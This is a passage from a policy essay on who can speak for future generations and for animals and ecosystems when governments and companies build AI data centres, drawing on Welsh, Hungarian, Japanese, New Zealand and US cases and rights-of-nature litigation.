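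The commissioner's strongest power is to review how well a public body is protecting future generations. The body must supply the information the commissioner requires, unless the law forbids it. It must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, unless it has good reason not to or chooses an alternative. It must also publish its response, including its reasons if it refuses to follow a recommendation.

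The commissioner cannot cancel a permit, fine a council or veto a budget. A review also covers a body's objectives and the steps it takes to meet them, so it is poorly suited to contesting a single planning application. The duty to give reasons is still valuable, because officials in many countries can ignore evidence about the next century without explaining why.

The commissioner's best-known success was in opposing a new 23-kilometre stretch of the M4 motorway, planned to cross the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland south of Newport. Sophie Howe, who held the post before Walker, argued in her *Proof of evidence* to a public inquiry that the road was "not in the best interests of future generations". The inquiry sat for 83 days, and the inspector recommended building the road.

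Wales's first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused the road in June 2019. Drakeford (2019) explained in *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport* that the cabinet had already decided it could not afford the project. He added that he would have refused it even with the money, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the damage to wildlife and the historic landscape. Howe's evidence may well have influenced that second reason. But the lack of money was enough to stop the road, so the case does not prove that the commissioner changed the outcome.

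Howe welcomed the decision, but she and the government still disagreed about what the Act required. *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (Clark, 2019) reported that Howe had arranged a meeting to discuss "fundamental differences" over its interpretation. Later, Walker urged a new government not to "take Wales backwards" before it had announced its plans for the M4 (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026) reported that the government then began an 18-month study of road options that could include a new motorway. Future generations need a proxy who can return to the same argument every few years, because a rejected project can be proposed again, and a wetland drained to build it usually cannot be restored.

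The wider record is mixed. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026) reports that 50 public bodies responded to the 50 recommendations in Walker's main report of 2025. They had adopted 22 per cent and accepted another 30 per cent. But it also says that public bodies do not always use their well-being objectives to guide their work. Walker told the BBC that he had been "frustrated at progress", and auditors warned of a failure to achieve "system-wide change" (BBC, *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*).

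The annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old in 2050, who thanks today's adults for clean air and says "you made life better for me". The message is a harmless way to make readers think about the future, but it illustrates the problem of accountability, because Walker's office wrote the thanks and no real child of 2050 can refuse to give them.

### The call for a pause on data centres in Wales

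AI has been among Walker's priorities for several years. In his strategy, he said AI could improve health care, transport and education, and asked that it also support human rights and fairness, according to Knowledge Hub's *Cymru Can* (2024). In November 2026 he went further and called for a pause on approving new AI data centres until Wales has national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*).

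The matter is urgent because so much construction is planned. Wales had about 154 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2024, according to *Data centres in Wales* (2026), a briefing from Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service. Five planned developments in Cardiff, Newport, Bridgend and Anglesey would add roughly 1,450 megawatts, more than nine times that capacity. If they ran at 80 per cent of capacity on a grid as clean as Britain's, they would emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Welsh planning policy does not explicitly mention data centres, so councils have little national guidance when they consider proposed sites.

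A proxy for future people has good reason to intervene at the national level, since the combined impact of data centres matters to future people far more than the impact of any one site. The countryside charity CPRW backed a pause on new data centres in Wales until someone can assess their collective impact, as Shipton (2026) reported in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*.

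Walker's call for a pause is legally weak because public bodies have to answer recommendations that the commissioner makes after a formal review, but not every public call. Unless he turns the proposed pause into such a recommendation, ministers can decline it without publishing a reason. Ministers can also take over planning decisions themselves. In November they "called in" an application for a huge data centre in east Cardiff, taking the decision away from the council less than 24 hours before its planning committee was due to meet (Shipton (2026), in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*). This was a victory for the objectors, but it only changed who would decide the application.

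Ministers also want the investment. The UK government has created two AI Growth Zones in Wales, areas where it helps companies build data centres faster. It expects the southern zone to bring £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs, some of them temporary. In September, Andy Burnham rejected a UK moratorium on data centres, saying they could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

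The Act's goals are so broad that it is easy to claim that almost any project complies. In January 2026 a member of the Senedd asked how the government was preparing for the water that AI data centres would use. The minister mentioned an advisory group and talks with operators, and said that developments would "continue to demonstrate how they contribute to our wellbeing outcomes" (Senedd, *WQ98006* (2026)). A promise to publish each site's expected water use in a drought year would have been easier to check.

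### Ombudsmen, committees and impact statements

Other countries have tried stronger and weaker versions of the same idea.

| Form | Example | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Wales, since 2016 | Review public bodies and make them answer recommendations | Cannot stop a project |
| Ombudsman | Hungary, since 2008 | Investigate complaints and take part in legal disputes | A later government reduced its independence |
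| Parliamentary commission | Israel, 2001 to 2006 | Examine bills and give parliament an opinion on them | Parliament did not renew it |
| Parliamentary committee | Finland, since 1993 | Study long-term issues and respond to the government's report on the future | Its members depend on today's voters |
| Impact statement | Proposed in the UK | Make officials describe long-term effects before deciding | Officials can write what ministers want to read |
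| Court claim | Philippines, Germany | Ask a judge to overrule the government | Slow, and needs a living claimant |

Israel's commissioner, the former judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill. Near the end of a session, a short delay could kill a bill, so his right to be heard gave him something close to a veto. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. They appointed nobody to succeed Shoham in 2006 and later abolished the post, which had no living constituency strong enough to defend it.

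Hungary's parliament elected its first ombudsman for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, in 2008. He could investigate complaints from the public, call on a polluter to stop and intervene in court. These powers gave the office a role in individual permits that the Welsh commissioner largely lacks. In 2012 a new constitutional arrangement made the ombudsman a deputy within the general human-rights ombudsman's office, with less freedom to act alone.

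The Hungarian deputy has still had some effect. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let landowners drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The president had referred the bill to the court, and the deputy had opposed it because of the risk to groundwater. The constitution protects natural resources for future generations, which gave the judges a rule to apply and made the deputy's expert opinion more effective than it would have been on its own.

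Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted longer than most such bodies, perhaps because it threatens nobody. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. The government submits a report on the future once each parliamentary term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technology but seldom handles bills. Such a committee could ask ministers how much electricity a national AI plan assumes in 2040, but it would be less likely to oppose a data centre that one of its members had promised to local voters.

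An impact statement costs less than a new office. John Bird, a member of the UK House of Lords, proposed a law that would have made public bodies assess the effects of their plans on future generations, but it did not pass. For the hypothetical 300-megawatt data centre, a statement could include the emissions over 30 years, which would be about 6.3 million tonnes if the grid stayed as clean as Britain's is now. It could also include the discount rate behind any estimate of the damage and who will pay to clear the site.

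Officials who want a project will be tempted to fill such a statement with reassuring phrases. The statement will not affect the decision without the safeguards of an environmental impact assessment, such as public comment and court review.

### Court claims and the 2025 climate opinion

Courts, unlike most proxies, can overrule a government. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of themselves and generations not yet born. The ruling established that living claimants could speak for later generations in that court, but it did not itself cancel any licence.

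Germany's Constitutional Court took a different approach in 2021, when it found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional. The law left too much of the emissions cutting until after 2030, which threatened the future freedom of people already alive. The court did not have to decide whether the unborn can have rights, because young claimants brought the case for themselves. Parliament tightened the targets within months, and people born later also benefit from the cuts.

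On 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, issued an advisory opinion on what states owe one another, and present and future generations, in relation to climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held unanimously that states must use their best efforts to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to act against emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels without proper care, may be breaking international law and may owe compensation.

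The court treated fairness between generations only as a principle that should guide how states interpret and carry out their other duties. It did not give unborn people a separate right to sue, nor did it appoint anyone to represent them. The opinion is not binding, though national judges can rely on its reasoning.

The opinion did not deal with AI, but a lawyer could use it against a government that approves new gas plants for data centres without considering their emissions. The lawyer would still need a living claimant, a court willing to hear the case and a link between the government's conduct and the harm. A national plan for dozens of data centres would be a better target than a single permit, because it affects the climate more and its planners have more alternatives. Even then, the court would probably decide years after construction had begun.

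### Asking people to speak from the future

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues in Japan have tried a method called Future Design. Some participants in a decision speak as members of a future generation, so the method does not depend on a permanent office.

In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory game with students. Groups of three played one after another, each group representing a generation. Every group discussed two options, chose one and divided the money among its members. Option A always paid 900 yen more than option B, but choosing it cut the amounts available to later groups by 900 yen.

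| Who is choosing | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 3,600 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Second group, if the first chose A | 2,700 yen | 1,800 yen |
| Second group, if the first chose B | 3,600 yen | 2,700 yen |

In a chain of five groups, the first group could gain 900 yen by choosing option A, but this would cost the four groups after it a total of 3,600 yen. Option B was therefore the sustainable choice. Only 28 per cent of groups without special instructions chose B. In other groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of future generations, and 60 per cent of these groups chose B.

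This is a large effect for such a simple change. The member who spoke for the future had no veto or extra vote, so the method avoids most of Jensen's objections. But the rest of the group could outvote that member, and 40 per cent of groups still chose the option that harmed later groups.

In a 2015 field trial, the town of Yahaba in north-eastern Japan invited residents to help with its long-term planning. Some groups argued as present residents and others as residents of 2060, and then the two sides negotiated a joint list of measures. Hara and colleagues (2019) reported that more than half of the agreed measures came from the 2060 groups. Those groups were also more willing to propose slow and difficult projects. The town later made Future Design part of its regular planning, and other Japanese cities, including Suita and Matsumoto, have tried it.

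Experiments elsewhere suggest that the result depends on who takes part and how. Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2017) ran a similar game in Bangladesh and found that rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than groups in the capital, Dhaka. The same researchers also tested a version for people deciding alone. Each participant first imagined being in the next generation and said what they would want the present one to do, then made the real choice as themselves. This made people less likely to pick the harmful option when earlier players had already done damage. In Nepal, Timilsina and colleagues found that asking groups to leave reasons and advice for their successors also encouraged sustainable choices.

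None of this shows that Future Design would restrain an AI company. The students played for small sums and knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group. Executives deciding whether to build a data centre have billions of dollars at stake, face competitors who may build first, and have only rough estimates of the harm. Some participants may also have chosen the sustainable option because they guessed the researchers hoped they would.

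The Yahaba trial is closer to real life, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. The residents who spoke for 2060 may have proposed different measures without proposing better ones, and nobody can yet ask the people of 2060 which they prefer. The residents were also planning for their own town, whereas a company's staff would have to imagine people elsewhere, perhaps in Mozambique or Louisiana, and might picture comfortable customers instead. The method would work better if the participants came from places that bear the burdens of building AI and had reliable figures to work from.

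### Counting the benefits of AI to future people

Any of these proxies would have to consider what future people could gain from AI as well as what they could lose. A vaccine or a better battery that researchers discover with AI in 2030 could help every later generation. A proxy who speaks only about emissions and water is acting as an environmental campaigner rather than representing the full range of future people's interests.

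Critics have accused the Welsh commissioner of this kind of one-sidedness about the economy. Nation.Cymru reported that Allen, a former Wales TUC researcher, called it "depressing" that one of the commissioner's reports dismissed growth as a "20th-century strategy". Children born into a poor region have an interest in good jobs too. But an AI Growth Zone helps them only if its jobs and tax revenue last, and most of the construction jobs are temporary.

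A discovery helps future people wherever the computers stood, but the harm from running those computers also depends on the local electricity grid. Future people would lose little if a pause in Wales led a company to move its data centre from Cardiff to another place with clean power, but they would lose if it moved to a country with a dirtier grid. A good proxy would ask both Walker's critics and supporters where the data centres would go during a pause.

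How the computers are used matters as much as where they are. Someone born in 2100 has much more to gain from drug research than from advertising, so a proxy should ask for evidence of how the computing is divided among uses, and for regular updates. A general promise that AI will cure diseases should count for little if the company will not say how much of its computing goes to medicine.

### Which proxy fits which decision

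A company's computing budget is the hardest decision for outsiders to influence, because no public body normally sees it before the board votes. Future Design would suit this decision, since a board could run the exercise in a day without revealing its plans. Directors could hear from a panel whose members, including some from the Global South, argue as people living in 2060, and then publish their response once the spending is public. But a company could fill its own panel with agreeable people, so it would be better for an outside body to choose the members and for the panel to have the right to publish a dissent. A law would probably have to require this, because a company that did it alone would worry about giving its rivals an advantage.

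For a permit, a written statement of long-term effects makes more sense than a separate proxy at every hearing, because a commissioner who attended them all would have time for nothing else. The statement could be part of the environmental impact assessment and cover the whole life of the site, including later expansion and the cost of removing it. An ombudsman with powers like those of Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations could take up the few cases with lasting local damage, such as the exhaustion of an aquifer. The animals and plants on the site would need someone else to speak for them, because their interests differ from those of future people.

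Future generations most need a permanent proxy, such as a commissioner, when a government drafts its national AI strategy. The strategy influences how many data centres a country builds and how it powers them, and ministers can still change it easily while it is a draft. The commissioner should see the draft and publish an opinion, and ministers should have to reply before they adopt the strategy. A parliamentary committee could question the commissioner and ministers in public. Courts would remain a last resort if the government ignored its legal duties.

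Israel and Hungary show how easily a government can weaken a proxy that becomes inconvenient. Parliament, not ministers, should therefore appoint the commissioner, for a single long term and with a budget that ministers cannot cut in retaliation. Living people would still choose the proxy, but it would not depend on the officials it has to criticise. Plaid Cymru, the governing party in Wales, has promised to review the 2015 Act and could use the review to require a published answer within a fixed time whenever the commissioner asks for a pause on a whole class of projects, as Walker has done with data centres.

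## Choosing someone to speak for animals and ecosystems

A commissioner for future generations can assume that people in 2100 will need food, water and shelter, as people do now. A spokesperson for nonhuman nature has less knowledge to rely on. They must first decide whose interests count, because a change that helps a species can kill individual animals, and a change that suits a river's fish can harm its birds. Someone must then find out what is good for a river, which may have no desires, or for creatures that cannot explain what they need.

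### An animal, a species or a river

Suppose a developer wants to build a data centre on a meadow with a pond full of newts. Ecologists could catch the newts and release them in a new pond nearby. If the new colony thrives, the species has lost nothing, but some newts will have died in the move. An advocate for individual animals would object to those deaths. An advocate for the species might welcome the move if the new pond were bigger, and an advocate for the meadow would ask about the beetles, sedges and fungi left behind.

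Philosophers disagree about which of these spokespeople is right. Peter Singer argues that only beings that can suffer or enjoy their lives have interests, which includes newts but not ponds. On this view, whether an animal has interests depends on whether it can feel, and nobody is sure whether insects can. In 2022, researchers at Queen Mary University of London found that bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls without any reward, as if playing. Paul Taylor held that every living thing, including plants, has a good of its own. The ecologist Aldo Leopold judged actions by their effect on the whole community of soils, waters, plants and animals, a standard that can justify shooting deer if they are stripping a hillside bare.

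Rivers are the hardest to speak for. A dam's reservoir suits ducks but ruins the river for salmon. When people say that a dam has harmed a river, they usually mean that the river is less like it was at some earlier time, or that it supports fewer of certain species. People choose which time and which species to use as the standard.

A developer can exploit this uncertainty without lying. If its consultants survey only legally protected species, nobody will mention the meadow's other species.

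### How to find out what an animal needs

Experts can guess wrongly about what animals prefer. In 1965 a British government committee recommended heavy metal mesh for the floors of hens' cages, thinking it kinder to their feet than thin chicken wire. When Hughes and Black (1973) gave hens the choice, the hens preferred the chicken wire.

Scientists can run similar tests on wild animals. McClure and colleagues (2013) fixed loudspeakers along half a kilometre of an Idaho ridge that had no road, and played recorded traffic noise for a few days at a time. Bird numbers fell by more than a quarter while the noise was on, and some species almost disappeared. Data-centre fans make a steadier sound than traffic, so birds might react differently to them. But a developer could run the same experiment on a proposed site before building, and it would cost very little compared with the data centre.

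Such experiments show what animals avoid, but not how much they lose or whether their loss should outweigh lower electricity bills in the nearest town. They also work only for animals that can move away. For mussels, ecologists have to rely on growth and survival, and for a river, on measurements such as flow, temperature and oxygen. Somebody still has to decide what level of each is good enough.

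### Guardians, experts and public defenders

The modern legal debate began with *Should Trees Have Standing?*, a 1972 article by the American law professor Christopher Stone. Under the law of the time, a polluted stream could not sue, and a landowner downstream could sue only for their own losses and keep the money without cleaning the water. Stone proposed that a court appoint a guardian, such as an environmental group, to sue in the stream's name. The court would count the damage to the stream itself, and any compensation would pay for its repair.

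Stone thought people exaggerated the difficulty of knowing what nature needs. He found it easier to tell that a lawn with dry, yellowing blades needs water than to tell whether "the United States" wants its lawyers to appeal a case. His argument is convincing for a lawn in a drought, but much less so when two groups of scientists disagree about what a river needs.

Justice William Douglas took up the idea the same year, in a dissent from a US Supreme Court ruling against the Sierra Club. He wanted a federal rule that let people sue "in the name of the inanimate object", as Native News Online's *Should trees have standing?* recounts. US federal courts still generally look for an injured person.

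The philosopher John O'Neill asked in 2001 what could entitle anyone to speak for nature. Nature, like future people, cannot choose or dismiss a representative, so O'Neill concluded that a claim to speak for it has to rest on knowledge of its interests, usually joined with care for them. A biologist may have that knowledge, and so may a fisherman who has worked the same river for forty years. O'Neill's test rules out a consultant who has never visited the river, but it provides no way to choose between the biologist and the fisherman when they disagree.

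The political theorist Robyn Eckersley argues that good intentions and expertise are not enough without an institution. She extends the all-affected principle to other species, so that everyone exposed to a risk should take part in the decision or have a representative. Among other measures, she proposes a public environmental defender's office with the power to act in politics and in court for other species and future generations. She would also write the precautionary principle into the constitution, so that officials could not treat a lack of proof of harm as proof of safety. For example, uncertainty about whether a data centre would drive all the birds from a wood would count against granting the permit.

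Writers on multispecies justice, including Danielle Celermajer and David Schlosberg, treat the relationships among humans, mussels, fish and water as a matter of justice because they all depend on one another. These writers object to representing each part of nature separately. Their approach describes a river better than a list of protected species does, but it gives officials less help when the relationships conflict, as they do whenever a town needs drinking water from the river.

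Bellina criticises rights of nature for taking the politics out of political disputes. This is a serious worry, because when a lawyer says that "the river" objects to a data centre, it is harder to see who chose that position and who would gain from it, such as landowners with a view or a rival water user. Opponents then appear to be arguing against nature instead of against their neighbours. A defender could reply that ordinary politics already leaves the river out, and that a right only means officials have to discuss it. Both points can be true. Guardians would do less harm to the debate if they had to publish their evidence, state who appointed them and disclose which other interests their position would damage.

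### Protected species and Meta's bee

People have built these ideas into several kinds of law and institution.

| Form | What it covers | Who speaks | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected-species law | Listed species and often their habitat | Agencies, and groups with standing to sue | Block or change a project |
| Legal person with guardians | One river, forest or lake | Named guardians | Act in the river's name, own land, join proceedings |
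| Local rights-of-nature law | A watershed or lake | Any resident | Sue, if the law survives in court |
| Director for nature | Whatever the company's decisions affect | Someone the company or a foundation appoints | Advise, and sometimes vote |
| Council of species | Species that participants choose | Volunteers | Make recommendations |

Protected-species law can protect a bee or a sturgeon without giving it rights. Under the US Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must make sure that projects they fund or permit are not likely to wipe out a listed species or destroy its critical habitat. The Act also bars anyone, including a company on its own land, from killing or harming a listed animal without permission. Private groups can sue to enforce these rules.

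Such a law may have stopped Meta from building a data centre. The Financial Times reported in November 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg had told staff a plan to build an AI data centre beside an existing nuclear plant had failed, partly because a rare bee species was found on nearby land. The report did not name the site or the species, and it mentioned other environmental and regulatory obstacles, so the bee may have played only a small part. No guardian had spoken for the bee, but its discovery created a legal risk that the company's planners had to take seriously.

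The law applies before construction and does not depend on anyone's goodwill, but it covers very few creatures. It would not protect Foster Hensel's honeybees in Boyce, which are farm animals of a common species. The unnamed bee did not stop Meta from building, either. The company has since started a much larger data centre in Louisiana, and in June 2025 it agreed to buy the output of a nuclear plant in Illinois.

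Laws that protect species also depend on officials to carry them out. In Washington state, the Department of Natural Resources had failed to propose critical habitat for the endangered western gray squirrel, although state law required it to. An appeals court confirmed in February 2026 that conservation groups could sue over this, according to Friends of the Columbia Gorge (2026), which campaigns for the squirrel. Governments can narrow these laws too. In April 2025 the Trump administration proposed to stop counting habitat destruction as harm to a listed animal.

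### The guardians of the Whanganui River

New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori of the river, whose grievances went back to the nineteenth century. The law treats the river as one living whole from the mountains to the sea, including its "metaphysical elements". The river has rights and duties, and owns the parts of the riverbed that used to belong to the Crown.

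Two people, together called Te Pou Tupua, act for the river. The Māori peoples with interests in it nominate one and the government nominates the other. Both are supposed to serve the river rather than whoever nominated them. A small advisory group supports them, and a larger body writes a strategy for the whole catchment. The larger body's members come from Māori groups, councils, power companies, environmental organisations and recreational users.

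The guardians can speak for the river in planning cases, look after its land and help run a NZ$30 million fund for its health. Officials must recognise and provide for the river's legal status in many kinds of decision. If a data-centre company applied for water, the guardians could give evidence and challenge a council that ignored them.

The law gives nobody ownership of the water and leaves existing permits in force, so a hydroelectric scheme can go on diverting water from the headwaters until its consents run out in 2039, and the river's guardians could not simply refuse. This compromise has probably helped the arrangement to last. Parliament passed the law after negotiating with the people who lived with the river, and it came with money, named guardians and a procedure.

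In March 2017 a court in northern India tried to do the same thing in a single judgment, declaring the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons and making state officials their guardians. The state government asked whether it would have to pay the victims when the rivers flooded, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling within four months.

### Lake Erie and Everett

American campaigners have mostly worked through local ballots. In August 2014 poisonous algae, fed largely by farm fertiliser, left about half a million people in and around Toledo, Ohio, without safe tap water for nearly three days. In February 2019 the city's voters passed the Lake Erie Bill of Rights, which gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue to enforce it.

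A farm sued the day after the vote. A year later a federal judge struck the law down as unconstitutionally vague, because a farmer could not tell how much fertiliser would violate the lake's right to flourish. The judge pointed to a clearer rule in Madison, Wisconsin, which restricted fertilisers containing phosphorus and had survived a legal challenge.

Everett, a city north of Seattle, voted in November 2024 to give the Snohomish River and its watershed legal rights. The measure passed by 56.7 to 43.3 per cent, according to My Everett News' *Everett Initiative Providing Legal Rights to Snohomish River Didn’t Hold Up* (2025). Residents could sue over harm from activities inside the city. They would not have had to prove the cause "to a scientific certainty", and the city would have had to spend any damages on restoring the watershed, according to the Snohomish County Auditor's *Local Voters’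 Pamphlet* (2024).

Sending the money to the watershed was one of Stone's good ideas. The rule on proof alarmed builders, who said it would invite frivolous lawsuits, but civil courts do not normally demand scientific certainty, so the rule was less radical than it sounded. Developers and a builders' association sued the city in January 2025. The city took the builders' side, so a nonprofit called Standing for Nature had to defend the measure. The Herald's *On Friday, a judge will consider whether the Snohomish River has rights* reported that the city's attorney argued existing federal, state and local rules already protected the river.

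In November 2025, Judge Jennifer Langbehn invalidated the voter-approved initiative that gave the Snohomish River legal rights. She ruled that it went beyond what a local initiative may do and conflicted with state and federal rules. She relied on an earlier Washington Supreme Court decision against a similar initiative in Spokane (The Herald's *Judge invalidates legal rights for Snohomish River approved by voters* (2025)). Built Green (2025), a building programme that sided with the plaintiffs, quoted her finding that the measure was "directly contrary to the water rights system established by the State". Standing for Nature said it would appeal. According to KUOW's *Can a watershed have legal rights?*, its lawyer, Rachel Kurtz-McAlaine, complained that residents again have to "prove personal injury" before they can act for the river.

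Better drafting might have saved the Toledo law, but not Everett's, because a city cannot rewrite a state's system of water rights. Campaigners would need a state law, but Florida, Ohio and Idaho have all moved to block local rights of nature, according to Native News Online. Florida's ban defeated a rights-of-nature measure for two rivers that 89 per cent of voters in Orange County had approved.

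### The Rappahannock Tribe and nine million gallons a day

The Rappahannock Tribe, a federally recognised nation in eastern Virginia, has a stronger position than a city because it makes its own laws. Its constitution gives the Rappahannock River the right to "exist, flourish, regenerate, and evolve" and to keep its natural flow, and any tribal member may go to court to enforce these rights, according to Native News Online's *Rappahannock Tribal Constitution Recognizes the Rights of the Rappahannock River*.

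Caroline County, between Fredericksburg and Richmond, wants to pump water from the Rappahannock River and discharge what is left after use into the Mattaponi. It first asked for 13.9 million gallons a day for homes and industrial cooling, according to Native News Online's *Rappahannock Tribe Raises Sovereignty and Environmental Concerns Over Caroline County Water Permit*. After objections in 2024, the county dropped industrial cooling from the request and reduced it to 9 million gallons (34 million litres) a day. Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) granted a 15-year permit in November 2025. The permitted maximum is more than twice what Google could have drawn from its wells in Cerrillos.

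The connection with AI is weaker than some accounts suggest. The county says the water is for residents and businesses, not for cooling data centres, although *Is “rights of nature” the right phrase?* (Trilling, 2026) describes it as intended for industrial use. CleanArc is building a $3 billion campus there with nearly a gigawatt of capacity and plans to use closed-loop systems that need little water (Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Announces CleanArc Data Centers Invests $3 Billion*). Another proposal would put at least eleven Amazon data centres in the county, using water from neighbouring Spotsylvania, according to the state's housing and community development department (Virginia DHCD, 2024).

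The tribe still has reason to ask. It estimates that the county now uses about one million gallons a day. Demand would have to grow by nearly 16 per cent a year to reach nine million within the permit's 15 years. A permit sets a maximum for the day of highest use, so average use would be lower, and the county also wants to rely less on its groundwater. Even so, the county has left itself room to use much more water, and a future county board could apply to put the cooling back.

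In January 2026 the tribe appealed against the permit in a Virginia state court. It says that DEQ refused to consult it meaningfully and did not notify it when the permit was approved. It also says that nobody has properly studied the transfer to the Mattaponi, and that the intake would lie in critical habitat for the endangered Atlantic sturgeon (Rappahannock Tribe (2026)). Its most ambitious claims rest on the Treaty of Middle Plantation, which Virginia's tribes made with the English Crown in 1677, and on reserved water rights, the idea that a Native nation keeps enough water for its present and future needs. The tribe argues that the withdrawal would interfere with its treaty rights to fish, gather and harvest oysters.

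The state asked the judge to dismiss the treaty and water-rights claims. Its lawyers argued that these were really claims for breach of a treaty, and that Virginia's Supreme Court had ruled in an earlier case about a reservoir near the Mattaponi reservation that nobody could bring such claims against the state (WVTF's *Rappahannock Tribe wins first round in legal case over potential harm* (2026)). They also invoked sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can be sued only if it agrees.

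On 8 June 2026 the judge rejected both arguments and let all four of the tribe's claims go ahead. *Judge rules Rappahannock Tribe's appeal of Caroline water permit can move forward* (Fredericksburg Free Press, 2026) reported that the judge also found the tribe's interests, including its ownership of land on the river, were enough for it to sue. DEQ and the county then had 30 days to file written answers, with a full hearing to follow. The ruling did not decide whether the permit is lawful.

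Two weeks later the Virginia Marine Resources Commission approved the intake itself by 8 votes to 0. Of 209 written comments, 206 opposed the project and none supported it, though most were written before the county dropped industrial cooling. The commissioners said that most objections concerned the DEQ permit and that their job was only to decide whether the structure would harm the river. They declined to wait for a study, due in 2028, for which the state has paid $800,000, of how such withdrawals affect its rivers (Fredericksburg Free Press' *VMRC approves Caroline’s water intake facility along the Rappahannock* (2026)).

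The commission did protect some animals. Water may enter the intake no faster than 0.25 feet per second, which gives fish a chance to swim away. One rule bans construction in the river from mid-February to the end of June, and the county agreed to further closed periods for freshwater mussels. Together, these restrictions leave about half the year for building. State wildlife officials also recommended finding the mussels around the site and moving them before work starts, an approach much like the one for the newts in the meadow.

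County officials told the commission that the withdrawal would take 0.5 per cent of the river's water, which implies a flow of 1.8 billion gallons a day. If a drought cut the flow to a tenth of that, the same withdrawal would take 5 per cent, so a limit tied to each day's flow would do more for fish than an assurance based on the average. The Virginia Institute of Marine Science, which advises the commission, expected the effect on the watershed to be minimal. The institute and the tribe disagree, though both have a good claim to speak for the river by O'Neill's test.

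The river's own rights have so far had little effect on the case. The judge reportedly relied only on the tribe's interests in its land, treaty and fishing. Trilling suggests that the tribe could have started in tribal court, where the river's rights are law. The White Earth Nation in Minnesota tried a similar route in 2021, when it sued state officials in its own court on behalf of wild rice, over a permit to pump groundwater during the building of an oil pipeline. White Earth's appeals court dismissed the case the following year because the officials were not members of the tribe and had acted outside the reservation.

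Bellina's criticism also partly applies here. The water system in Bowling Green, a town in Caroline County, has more than twice the alpha radiation that the state allows in drinking water, and the tribe says that it does not oppose a safe supply for residents (Rappahannock Tribe's *Learn more about our efforts to Protect the Rappahannock River*). The two sides disagree about how much water the county needs and whether it could buy some elsewhere, which a right to flourish cannot settle. The phrase may still have helped the tribe explain to its members and the public why it was fighting, and the legal scholar James Salzman told Trilling that this may be its most powerful use.

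Some Indigenous people dislike the legal vocabulary. Frank Bibeau, a tribal attorney who advised the Rappahannock and worked on the wild rice case, told Trilling that calling a river a person "might be seen as an insult", because the river is a relative to whom people owe duties. Samuel Gensaw III, a Yurok fisherman on the Klamath River in California, is more concerned with salmon than with legal terms. His tribe made the Klamath a legal person in 2019, but he said, "I really don't feel the difference".

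### A director for nature

Companies make many decisions that never reach a court or a permit hearing. In 2022 Faith In Nature, a British maker of soap and shampoo, changed its constitution so that one director represents nature. Lawyers and environmental experts fill the seat, which carries a vote. The other directors have to hear that person's argument before they decide, but they can outvote them.

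Such a director could speak on a computing budget before the board approves it. But the company could choose someone agreeable, as it could with a panel for future people. A Dutch model called the zoöp partly prevents this because an independent foundation supplies a "speaker for the living", who advises the organisation's board but cannot block its decisions. An AI company would also be a much harder test than a soap maker whose customers already expect it to care about nature. A single director who opposed a $10 billion data centre would need access to the site studies and a budget for independent ecologists.

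Councils of species are less formal. In the 1980s, the environmentalists John Seed and Joanna Macy devised the Council of All Beings, a workshop in which each participant chooses an animal, plant or landscape, makes a mask and speaks as that being. More recent versions bring in scientists and discuss an actual river or plan. They resemble the Japanese exercises in which residents argue as people of 2060, except that participants will experience old age but never life as another species.

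A council in which people speak as other species can raise concerns that planners have missed, such as the effect of a site's lights on moths. But people tend to choose otters and owls over parasites, and to give the species they choose human opinions. Organisers could instead draw species at random from a survey of the site and require speakers to cite evidence. Someone speaking as an eel, for example, would have to say what water temperature eels tolerate.

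### Nonhuman welfare in AI rules

AI rules rarely mention animals. In its non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, UNESCO asks governments and companies to protect the environment and ecosystems throughout an AI system's life. That would cover data centres, but the recommendation doesn't create a spokesperson for animals or ecosystems, or a procedure for choosing one.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter lists the environment and "non-human welfare" among the examples developers should consider when they look for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from what their models can do.

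This has little practical effect. The code requires every signatory to fully assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Animal welfare is not one of them. A company must consider it but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The AI Act's own definition of systemic risk lists health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so harm to animals would have to fit under one of those headings. The code also concerns what a model does once it exists, so it might apply to a model that helped poachers find rhinos, but not to the destruction of newt habitat to build the model's data centre.

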